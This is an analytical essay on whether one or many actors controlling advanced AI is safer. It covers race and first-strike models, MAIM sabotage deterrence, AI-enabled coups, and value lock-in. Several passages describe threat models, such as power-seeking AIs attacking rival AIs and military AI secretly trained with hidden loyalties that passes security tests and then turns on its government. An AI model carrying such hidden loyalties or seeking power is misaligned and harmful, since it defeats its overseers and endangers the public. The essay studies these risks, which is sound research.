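If s is 50%, the hazard falls from 1% with two owners to 0.02% with ten. If s is 10%, it rises from 1.8% to nearly 4%. Adding an owner lowers the hazard only when the number of owners, n, is already above (1−s)/s, which is nine if s is 10%. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the disagreement is largely about detection. Herd imagines attackers who build underground or far from Earth, which implies a low s. Extra watchers would add little if they all used the same methods and missed the same things.

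Herd concedes that humanity could survive with a handful of superintelligent systems under a few governments, "but not indefinitely", unless those systems invent better ways to cooperate than people have. He notes that the world has so far survived a nuclear standoff, though with only nine participants. He hopes that the first people to own AGI will see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits and use their AI to enforce the ban with as little force as possible. This would concentrate control, but he intends it to be temporary, with the holders eventually handing over to an AI that serves everyone's values.

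### Honest mistakes by actors who can each act alone

Independent controllers may cause a catastrophe even without malice or rivalry. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth believes that the benefits exceed the harms and goes ahead. The country with the most optimistic estimate therefore decides for everyone.

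In this model, every actor wants what is best for all but estimates an action's value with random error. If the action is harmful, each actor has a chance p of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one of n actors does so is 1−(1−p)^n, the same formula as for independent controllers. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16% when the action's true value is −1 and 0.13% when it is −3.

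| Number of actors | Chance that someone acts, true value −1 | Chance that someone acts, true value −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 29% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 58% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 97% | 2.7% |

The size of the harm matters only relative to the actors' errors in estimating it. Even twenty well-meaning actors will probably avoid a disaster that is obvious to everyone. The curse is much worse when experts disagree widely, as they do about the risks of advanced AI. As with the yearly hazard, if the actors shared errors, the risk would rise more slowly with the number of actors than it does in the table.

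One remedy for the unilateralist's curse is to let a single actor decide. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that only the tallest person may act, which removes the curse but leaves everyone exposed to that person's errors. If the action's true value is −1, the risk that it is taken falls from 58% with five independent actors to 16% with one. A majority vote among the five would reduce the risk to about 3%, because most of them would have to be wrong. The curse therefore supports collective decisions more strongly than it supports a monopoly, provided that the losers of a vote obey the result. Bostrom and colleagues consider a country that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the outcome, and a vote would restrain such a country only if someone could stop it.

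Actors can also reduce the risk without communicating, by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one version of the model, four actors do best if each proceeds only if it estimates the action's value to be above 1, rather than above zero. The chance that at least one of them takes an action whose true value is −1 then drops from 50% to about 9%. This works only if the actors know roughly how many others could take the same action and trust them to be equally cautious.

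The curse also applies in reverse, when any one party can block a good proposal. If five countries must all approve a safety treaty whose true value is +1, the chance that at least one wrongly rejects it is also 58%. Bostrom and colleagues cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. An agreement that requires unanimity could therefore fail to restrain AI developers even if every government wanted it to succeed.

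History provides mixed support. In 1859 Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Yet Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks have often been responsible for progress, and that it is unclear whether more conformity would have helped. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, goes further, citing people such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman and arguing that loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of improving things already limit unilateral action. It adds that the harms of weapons technology are widely understood, and that altruists who act alone are a minor factor in that field.

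Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that existing institutions often make individual errors harmless. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later stages of testing could catch the problem. This protection is weakest for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated areas, and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three.

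The unilateralist's curse applies to any action that others cannot easily block or undo, even if attackers have no advantage in war. If defenders could patch every system within an hour of a reckless release, the developer's mistake would be expensive but not catastrophic. But a single mistaken release of a self-improving AI that nobody could shut down might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Does AI favour attackers?

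Herd's argument depends most on whether AI is offence-dominant, meaning that it makes attack easier or cheaper than defence. In a footnote, Herd cites Eli Tyre, who reached a similar conclusion. Tyre argues that a pre-emptive pivotal act is necessary if conflict between powerful AI systems comes down to a technology that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if people can develop and use that technology cheaply or quietly. Tyre thinks this is likely because attackers will look for the least defended route, so good security in most areas does not help much if one is left open.

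*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, another forum essay, concludes from similar reasoning that some monopoly is unavoidable. It argues that launching two pandemics at once is much cheaper than preparing for several, and that an attacker can defeat missile interceptors with faster missiles, more missiles or a bomb in a shipping container. Even if societies solved ordinary pathogens, they might face mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. The essay therefore rejects the strategy of spreading defensive AI as widely as possible. It adds that a given AI system quickly becomes cheaper to train, so preventing its spread gets harder and more invasive over time. This is a reason to act early, but it also means that a monopolist would need to police more and more people to keep its monopoly.

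Critics of Herd reply that few fields favour attackers so heavily. Biotechnology probably comes closest, while in cryptography the defender has the advantage, a point conceded in the essay on offence-dominant weapons. Even where defence costs more than attack, defenders may still be able to pay for it, because they usually have far more money. If a $1 million attack took $10 billion to guard against, defence would cost ten thousand times as much as attack, but only about 0.01% of world output. Greater wealth doesn't help if no defence exists, or if the attack comes before anyone has thought of one. None of these works measures the balance between attack and defence. They rely on examples from nuclear weapons, disease and hacking, and it is uncertain how well these apply to AI that could also invent new defences.

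Even strongly offence-dominant weapons make a better case for having few controllers than for having one. The essay on such weapons predicts that the United States and China will monopolise superintelligence together. It then relies on deterrence within the ruling group, because leaders who care about ordinary people could threaten to retaliate against colleagues who wanted to get rid of them. If deterrence works among those leaders, it might also work among a few rival governments. Justifying a move from few controllers to one would require a further reason to think that deterrence among the few will eventually fail, and that trying to replace it would be less dangerous. The attempt could provoke a war to prevent a monopoly, and *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that even the belief that one project was about to take over might start one.

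## Mathematical models of AI races and first strikes

The formula for several independent controllers, 1−(1−p)^n, treats each controller's risk p as fixed however many rivals it has. In race models, developers instead choose their own risk, usually by giving up safety for speed. A second group of models covers when the first AI or state to pull ahead would attack the others, which affects how dangerous it would be to establish a monopoly.

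### Why more teams usually take more risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. When μ is high, differences in capability affect who wins much more than differences in safety do. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1−E, where E is the enmity between teams. Teams do not mind who wins if E is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if E is 1.

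The incentive is easiest to see when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth sE. Its AI also becomes more dangerous by ε, but that matters to the team only if it wins, which happens one time in n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(nE), so the chance of disaster is

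1 − μ/(nE)

or zero if μ is larger than nE. Extra teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so gives less weight to the danger of its own AI.

If teams know only their own capability, stronger teams take more precautions than weaker ones. If they know every team's capability, the winner's safety level depends on its lead over the second-place team. The table applies the paper's formulas with E set to 0.5.

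| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams make the race safer in one case, when skill matters a lot and capabilities are secret. The risk then falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. This exception does not hold at full enmity, where going from two teams to five raises the risk from 5% to 17%.

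Reducing enmity between teams can lower the risk of disaster as much as reducing the number of teams. In the model, five fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities have an 83% chance of disaster when μ is 1. Removing three of them lowers it to 67%, and so does halving the enmity among all five. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects.

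The model is much less informative about monopoly. A lone team would win anyway, so it would choose complete safety, which is defined as having zero risk of disaster. Suppose that even an AI built with every precaution had a 20% chance of causing a disaster, because everyone's alignment methods shared a flaw. The teams would make the same choices as before. With two teams, μ at 1, E at 0.5 and no secrets, the risk would be 53%, against 20% for a lone team, so eliminating the competition would reduce the risk by 33 percentage points instead of 42.

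### Luck, laggards and losers who keep building

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. Their "decisiveness" parameter sets how reliably the state with the higher score wins. A state that is 0.5 ahead wins 62% of the time if decisiveness is 1, and 99% of the time if it is 10. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because skimping on safety does little to improve a state's chances when luck largely determines the winner.

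Luck also changes the result about information. In the paper's main example, openness about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, openness is safer because states that discover a large gap between them relax, which reduces the danger more than discovering a close race increases it. The paper illustrates the model with four historical cases, one for each combination of secrecy or openness with a small or large gap. Because the cases were chosen as illustrations, they show how the model might apply but do not test it.

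One of their extensions lets the loser's technology cause a disaster too, which makes it closer to lasting distributed control than a race with a single winner is. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, each chooses only 55% of the safety level it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered (unless complete safety was already the best choice). Each state chooses less safety because part of the benefit of its caution now goes to its rival.

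*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines what happens when one of two competing states is behind and may catch up. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, it does not use the risky technology unless it draws level. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners on safety to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A leader moving toward a monopoly over a hostile rival might therefore have to pass through a period when the rival is far enough behind to be desperate but still strong enough to gamble.

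They also find that safety improvements can backfire, because a state that has avoided the most dangerous version of a technology may start using it once it becomes somewhat safer.

### When states would choose to pause

A race is not the only possible outcome between rivals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two self-interested states would both hold back from superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe with a probability of 15%, a figure based on expert surveys, and a winner that paused never does. The outcome depends on four parameters:

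- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage W, from 0 to 1, which leaves a safe loser with a payoff of 1−W
- the cost of catastrophe D, measured against a safe win worth 1
- technological uncertainty σ, which makes victory depend less on capability

Armstrong and colleagues did not allow for a catastrophe worse than total defeat, but here D can be as large as a state believes it to be. Let L be a state's chance of losing if both states pause. If its rival pauses, the state also prefers to pause when

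D ≥ (W/0.15) × (1−e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1

If its rival races, it prefers to pause only when

D ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ)−1) × L − 1

The two thresholds produce four "strategic worlds", which differ in the outcomes that neither state could improve on by changing only its own choice. The examples below apply the formulas to a case where the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1).

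| World | Stable outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal states, D above 8.9 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Equal states, D between 1.6 and 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Leader 0.2 ahead, D between 1.4 and 3.6 |
| Preemption | Both race | Equal states, D below 1.6 |

In the Trust world, both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but neither wants to pause alone. Inspections could be enough to keep the peace there without a monopoly. Sharing the gains would also help. If the loser kept 30% of the value of a win, equal states could sustain a pause once D reached 0.8, instead of 1.6.

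A clear lead can promote or prevent a mutual pause, depending on D. When D is 2, equal states can sustain a mutual pause, but a state that is 0.2 behind will race while the leader pauses. When D is 4, equal states might still race, but the same gap makes a mutual pause the only stable outcome.

In the model, a state that pauses can still win, so a "pause" amounts to running a slower but perfectly safe programme. A real moratorium, by contrast, would deny both states the prize while it lasted, which would change the thresholds.

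Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would raise D as states perceive it. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. These show growing concern but don't measure how much advantage a government would give up because of it. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model includes only two states. Roussel and colleagues expect that more states would make a pause harder to sustain, but they have not modelled this.

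### When one AI could defeat the others

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model what happens after the race, when autonomous AI systems that seek power may attack one another. The first such AI starts preparing an attack as soon as it can, and the second starts preparing a defence when it reaches the same stage. The first AI prevails if

attack time < lag time + defence time

Lag time is how far the second AI is behind the first. The time each AI takes to become capable of attack or defence appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. The defender is at a disadvantage because it has to make up for the lag as well as prepare its defence.

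If the lag averages 60 units of time, attack time 6 and defence time 3, with small random variation in each, a single winner is almost certain. If the averages are 15, 30 and 3, the chance is about 0.3%. In a third example, someone expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days. They assign a 91% probability to the lag exceeding attack time, and another 1% to the lag being shorter than attack time but defence taking longer than attack. The chance of a single winner is then at least 92%, and could be higher because lag and defence time can together exceed attack time even when neither does separately.

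An AI that could win might still decide not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 1, leaving its rival alone at 0.5 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 50%. If a failed attack is instead worth 0.4, a 17% chance is enough. Retaliation or a loss of trade would therefore discourage attacks even without better defences.

More AIs make a single winner less likely, because an attacker has to defeat all the others and divide its resources among them. An attacker with an independent 92% chance of defeating each rival would defeat five rivals 66% of the time and ten rivals 43% of the time. An AI that does not know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself. These results are more favourable to distributed control than Herd's argument that each additional owner of AI is another potential attacker.

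Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several surviving AIs would be safer for humanity than one. If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single winner would probably be misaligned, while about a tenth of a large population would be aligned. They admit that long wars between AIs could reverse this judgement by making humanity a "civilian casualty". The example doesn't show whether the aligned tenth could protect people from the rest.

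These results do not transfer directly to governments or companies that own obedient AI. The model assumes that a successful attack permanently disables its target, that a completed defence works against every later attack, and that bargaining is impossible. A state that has lost its data centres may still have nuclear missiles, and its opponent's leaders may refuse to risk millions of lives. Still, the role of lag in the model suggests why the AI Futures Project's estimate of a four-to-eight-month national lead matters. An attack that took less than four months to prepare would come before the rival had started building a defence.

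### Sabotage as deterrence

A state that expects a rival to gain a monopoly could attack first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this danger to create stability, through a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). As *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains, if one state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing the data centres. Because every state could expect this response, none would make the attempt, and control of AI would remain distributed.

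Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study because it could buy time for safety research and diplomacy, but they doubt it would stay stable. Algorithms and chips keep improving, so developers will eventually need fewer of the huge data centres that make good targets. Better security may also defeat spies and hackers, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. A state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training a dangerous system there.

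Deterrence also requires everyone to share beliefs about AI. A government that expects little from superintelligence will not see why its rivals would go to war over a data centre, and may ignore their warnings. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare this with the danger that somebody has not heard the message in nuclear deterrence. They also note the concern that states under such a regime would train AI to defeat an adversary, which could encourage the power-seeking that alignment researchers try to prevent. But an unrestrained race would increase the risk of nuclear war too, and they cannot say which risk is greater.

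*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another critique of MAIM, proposes restraint, mutual assurance and resilience instead of threats to attack. These measures might reduce the fear of a sudden monopoly without requiring either side to prepare strikes on the other.

The need for sabotage depends on whether a lead in AI would bring dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that an actor might have to be far ahead, for example with AI at level 30 on some scale while its rivals are at level 15. They say AI companies cannot currently stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights. Such theft would make a large gap hard to open, so a monopoly would be less likely and rivals would have less reason to start a war over one. But if AI began to improve itself very quickly, a gap might open before anyone could steal the latest model.

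### Preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in the RAND study *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios in which AGI might lead to preventive war. They judge such a war unlikely, but more likely to be started to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

That ordering counts against MAIM, which relies on lagging states being willing to attack, though they might still use sabotage short of war. The ordering also affects the break-even calculation for monopoly, which includes the transition risk c only once. If the monopolist is the more likely attacker, the danger of war can return each time a new challenger comes close to catching up.

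Suppose a monopolist confronts one challenger every ten years, and each confrontation has a 2% chance of becoming a catastrophic war. This would add about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly residual hazard. In the earlier example, the chance of a good outcome after a century under a monopoly would fall from 65% to 53%. The monopoly would then have the better chance of a good outcome only if the yearly hazard under distributed control exceeded 0.63%, instead of 0.43%.

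Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter as much as its capabilities. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, draws a dilemma from the RAND study in his newsletter *Import AI 430*, which is that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to go to war over it. The moratorium model suggests that the effect depends on what they hear, since leaders have a stronger reason to race or attack if they think the winner will dominate the world, and a stronger reason to pause if they think the winner may lose control of its AI.

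### Which results survive a change of assumptions

The effect of hostility is the most robust. Greater hostility never lowers the risk in the three race models, and in the moratorium model a larger winner's advantage makes a pause harder to sustain. This agreement depends partly on a shared assumption that making AI safer slows its development. If unreliable AI also failed to win customers or battles, developers would have less reason to cut corners, even if they were very hostile to each other.

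The claim that fewer competitors are safer is less secure. Among these race models, only Armstrong and colleagues' model varies the number of competitors, and in it, having fewer competitors can increase risk when capabilities are secret. The model's finding that openness increases risk is also conditional, because it depends on how decisive the race is. The claim that one controller is safer than two has even less support, because the race models give no independent estimate of how dangerous a sole controller would be.

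Small changes in payoffs can also change the advice to states. Many advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, equal to the payoff for mutual restraint, because they doubt that the winner would dominate. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Yet in their table, racing is never worse for a state than holding back, and it is better if the rival races (1 instead of 0). Their case for restraint therefore depends on their further claim that a state can use its own restraint, deterrence or agreements to make its rival less likely to race.

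Most of these models also treat the contest as a single event, whereas the argument for monopoly concerns a danger that recurs every year. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a series of game models to include cumulative risks from misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Root finds that these risks could create conditions for states to cooperate on nonproliferation, which would limit how many actors control advanced AI without any of them having to defeat the rest.

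## Arguments about misuse, fixed values and total failure under one controller

Race models end when one actor wins, but that actor could then abuse its power, entrench itself or fail. What happens then affects three terms in the break-even condition: the residual hazard m, the chance q of a permanently bad regime, and the share λ of value that would survive under it.

### Ruling without helpers

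Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed the cooperation of many other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall or talk to the press, and engineers can resign. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to do these people's jobs would remove the need for their cooperation. A very small group, perhaps a single person, could then take power even in an established democracy.

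The most visible route is to replace staff with AI loyal to the head of an institution. A president could fill the army and the civil service with systems that obey the president instead of the law. Each replacement might look like an ordinary saving, and the danger might become obvious only when few people who could refuse an order were left.

Hidden loyalties are harder to spot. The leaders of an AI project could secretly train systems to serve them. For example, military robots could pass every security test, then turn on the government and its head of state after being deployed. If developers use each generation of AI to build the next, a hidden loyalty could also spread to later models whose buyers have no reason to suspect it.

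Suppose a few executives or officials had sole use of AI that was far better than people at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. Even without robots at first, they could gradually build up their power until they were able to take over. Opponents with weaker AI might not work out what they were doing in time to stop them.

A monopoly gives its holder exclusive access to the most advanced AI from the start, at least relative to the rest of the world. It also makes hidden loyalties harder to find, because no independent developer has a model good enough to inspect the monopolist's. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose several remedies that depend on more than one party, such as AI projects sharing their best systems with several stakeholders and governments buying AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. A national monopoly could do some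 of this by hiring rival contractors and giving courts and legislators access to its best models. A single firm would have to set up such checks on itself.

The best reply is that people can choose which orders AI obeys. Human soldiers have often fired on crowds, and a plotter needs only one willing regiment. If developers trained every military system to refuse unlawful orders, and the training worked, none would help the plotter. But a dominant actor controls the training, and perhaps the law as well, so this protection requires someone else to write the rules, check that the systems follow them and approve any retraining.

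Distributed control also creates more places where a coup could happen. If each of five AI powers had an independent 5% chance of a coup over some period, the chance of at least one would be 23%, compared with 5% for a monopolist. But the chance of coups in all five would be about one in three million. A monopoly makes a successful coup less likely, but if one succeeds, no free power remains to resist it. That matters less if, as Herd expects, a captured power can defeat the others by striking first.

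### How a regime could become permanent

Totalitarian regimes, which demand everyone's complete subservience to the state, have so far ended through defeat from outside, resistance at home, or the death of a leader whose successors wanted something different. The careers advice charity 80,000 Hours explains how a ruler could use advanced AI to prevent each of these. Automated armies and a lead in weapons research could defeat foreign rivals. Surveillance could then reveal anyone, at home or abroad, developing technology that might threaten the regime. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* adds that better lie detectors could keep everyone but true believers out of important jobs, making defection less likely.

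Succession is the hardest of the three to solve. In a 2005 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan thinks totalitarian states face a dilemma. They need successors who believe in the system if they are to last, but keeping up with freer rivals requires exposing those same people to the outside world, which weakens their belief. A totalitarian government with no free rivals would not face this dilemma.

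Caplan looked mainly to biology for ways a regime might solve the problem. In a passage that appears in Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, he imagines a ruling party that uses genetic tests to exclude people inclined to think critically, or that breeds loyal citizens and raises them in state orphanages. AI could solve the problem more directly, because a dictator might not need a human successor. 80,000 Hours describes a ruler who gives an AI system full control of the army, surveillance and cybersecurity, and instructs it to pursue the same goals after the ruler's death.

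The most detailed case that such a system could stay faithful is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. People forget, reinterpret and die, whereas a computer can store a description of a set of values and repair any damage to it. Suppose five copies exist, each digit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of changing between checks, and the majority version always replaces the others. A wrong digit survives a check only if that digit has changed in at least three copies, and the chance of that is about one in a hundred thousand trillion. The institution could test each new AI system against the stored values before giving it any power, and spread its copies widely enough to survive local disasters. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that the institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if no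 outside power was strong enough to stop it.

Storing values perfectly does not settle how to apply them to new situations. Judges disagree about constitutions whose wording has not changed for centuries, and an AI told to "protect the nation" would eventually have to decide what counts as the nation. According to the report, the institution could resolve such questions by also preserving digital copies of minds that hold the original values, restarting them in their original state and asking them. Nobody has the technology to do this. The whole scheme also requires developers to have solved alignment, because a ruler who cannot make AI reliably obey cannot use it to rule after death. If alignment fails, the danger is that AI itself takes over.

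MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) lists AI-run institutions among the developments that could make a state of affairs last. Death has always limited how long one person's values can dominate, and medicine or digital minds might remove that limit. People might also alter their own minds so that they could never abandon a belief. If science eventually runs out of important discoveries, no new invention will threaten whoever is in charge. Before then, rapid invention could make permanent rule harder, because a ruler would have to survive repeated upheavals.

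80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1%. That estimate includes a 5% chance that a dictator would succeed if permanent rule were technically possible and somebody tried to achieve it. The 5% is low partly because the rest of the world would resist. A monopoly on AI would weaken that resistance, so the figure should be higher for a world with a dominant actor.

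### Caplan's estimates

Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, gives a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and raises it to 25% if only one country remains.

The three numbers imply that Caplan saw at most about a one-in-five chance of the world coming under one government. A totalitarian state could unify the world by conquering every other country, in which case totalitarianism would cause the unification. The numbers therefore do not show that unification would make totalitarianism 250 times as likely, and the 25% probably overstates the danger of a union that democracies formed by agreement. All of these figures are one economist's judgement and do not come from a model.

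It is also unclear which of them applies to a monopoly on AI. If a democracy held the monopoly and let other countries keep their own governments, there would still be almost 200 states, and its citizens could still compare their lives with lives elsewhere. Caplan's dilemma would still partly apply. But none of those states could defeat the monopolist if it turned tyrannical, so the risk would probably fall between his two extremes.

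The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* describes a democratic world government with a 1% chance each year of falling to a dictator, and gives the risk over a century as 37%. The correct figure is 63%, since 37% is the chance that democracy survives, so the mistake makes the essay's case look weaker than it is.

A yearly risk of capture also changes the break-even calculation, which treated q as a single 20% chance. Suppose instead that the monopoly starts out well but has a 1% chance each year of turning into a permanent tyranny worth nothing. With a transition risk of 10% and a residual yearly hazard of 0.1%, the chance of a good outcome after a century is 30%, compared with 37% for distributed control with a yearly hazard of 1%. The monopoly does better only if the yearly chance of capture is below about 0.8%. If distributed control has a yearly hazard of only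 0.2% and the comparison has no time limit, the yearly chance of capture must be below 0.08% for the monopoly to do better.

Caplan also worries about how people would justify a monopoly. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his view, fascism and communism both taught that only great sacrifices could overcome a grave danger to the world. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the rationale for a world government, and that uniting against threats to humanity might be the greater threat. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who asks for emergency powers, but it doesn't help us judge whether a particular danger is exaggerated. A government would also be wrong to ignore a real danger because earlier alarms were false.

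One reader of Caplan's 2005 post replied that a world federation could be safer than a national government, because dictators usually need a foreign enemy to justify their powers and a federation would have none. It would also have no army for a dictator to take over. This might be true of a government that did little except settle disputes between countries. But a monopolist that had to stop everyone else from building advanced AI would need powerful police, and could treat any skilled programmer as a potential enemy.

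### Failure with nobody left to help

Even a well-meaning dominant actor could fail, through a bad decision, a flawed AI system or slow decay. Bostrom lists this "single point of failure" as a drawback. Rivals can contain or repair the damage after a failure, and they can show that something is going wrong before it gets worse. The Cato Institute essay stresses the second benefit. Governments compete for businesses and skilled workers, so they have reasons to copy what works elsewhere, and people can leave badly run countries. Under a world government, people would have nowhere else to go and little to compare it with.

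Redundancy works best when failures are independent. If each of three controllers has a 10% chance of failing over some period, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one fault disables many parts of a system at once, and even a small amount of it removes most of this benefit. Let c be the chance of a fault that hits everyone, and r each controller's chance of failing for its own reasons if there is no such fault. The chance that all n fail is then

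c + (1−c) × r^n

In the table, every controller has a 10% chance of failing, and the columns differ in how much of that 10% comes from the shared fault.

| Controllers | None of the risk shared | A tenth shared | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10% |

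If a tenth of the risk is shared, going from three controllers to ten makes almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining danger comes from the shared fault. Independently owned AI developers could still share a fault if they used the same training method, bought the same chips or copied each other's models.

Shared faults weaken the case for a monopoly too, as the calculation of combined hazard showed. The number of controllers matters less when more failures have a common cause.

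The table covers failures that the other controllers can contain, such as an economic collapse or a disastrous government. It does not apply to failures that spread to everyone, such as the release of an engineered pandemic. Each extra controller increases the risk of these. If each controller has an independent 10% chance of failing, three controllers are safer than one only if less than about a third of failures spread. With ten controllers, the limit is about a tenth. Bostrom gives a historical example of harm spreading between independent societies, in which European inventions for crossing oceans and fighting far from home destroyed civilisations in the Americas and elsewhere that had invented none of them.

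### If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned

The same issues arise in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, which they use to argue that many surviving AI systems would be safer for humanity than a single winner. But if each AI independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the average share of aligned AI is 10% in both cases. The chance that at least one is aligned rises from 10% with one AI to 65% with ten and 90% with 22, so several AIs are better if a minority of aligned systems can protect people, perhaps by bargaining or threatening to retaliate. The chance that all are aligned falls from 10% with one AI to 1% with two, so a single AI is better if any one misaligned system can kill everyone. If each AI controls an equal share of the future and uses it according to its own values, the expected result is the same however many there are.

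The chance of having at least one ally also depends on whether developers succeed or fail at alignment independently. If they all use the same method, they might all succeed or all fail together, and the chance would then be 10% however many AIs there were. If full independence and shared success or failure were equally likely, ten AIs would give humanity a 38% chance of at least one ally.

The example is about AI systems that act for themselves, so it does not necessarily count against a human monopoly. A government in sole control of AI could run ten systems trained in different ways and have them check one another. Those systems might vary more than the systems of competing companies that copy the same successful design. However, the same officials would choose all ten systems and decide what to do when the systems disagreed.

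### What a single controller could do better

A dominant actor can spend more on safety because no competitor will overtake it in the meantime or benefit from its caution without contributing. Suppose that extra spending reduced its chance of failure from 10% to 4%. It would then be safer than any number of controllers that each had a 10% risk, half of it shared, because the chance of them all failing together would be at least 5%. If only a tenth of their risk was shared, the dominant actor would have to reduce its own risk to about 1% to match three of them. These comparisons assume that the controllers can contain one another's failures. If they can't, the comparison is more favorable to the dominant actor.

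However, nothing would force a monopolist to spend more. If it became complacent and had an accident, customers and governments could not switch to a more careful supplier, as they could in a competitive market.

Distributed control can also lead to lock-in. 80,000 Hours suggests that totalitarianism is most likely to shape the long-term future if a regime entrenches itself in one great power, without conquering the others, and influences decisions such as how countries govern space. On Caplan's argument, tyranny could also last without a world government if every government were totalitarian, because there would be no free country to serve as a comparison. George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face for ever, which the Cato Institute essay uses to describe a global totalitarian state, comes from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the world is divided among three rival superstates,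 none of which can defeat the others.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill also considers the possibility that people will settle other star systems and find them easy to defend. The first division of territory could then last indefinitely, even without a central authority to enforce it, and a race for territory could lock in the values of whichever groups moved fastest. A dominant actor could prevent such a race or take all the territory for itself.

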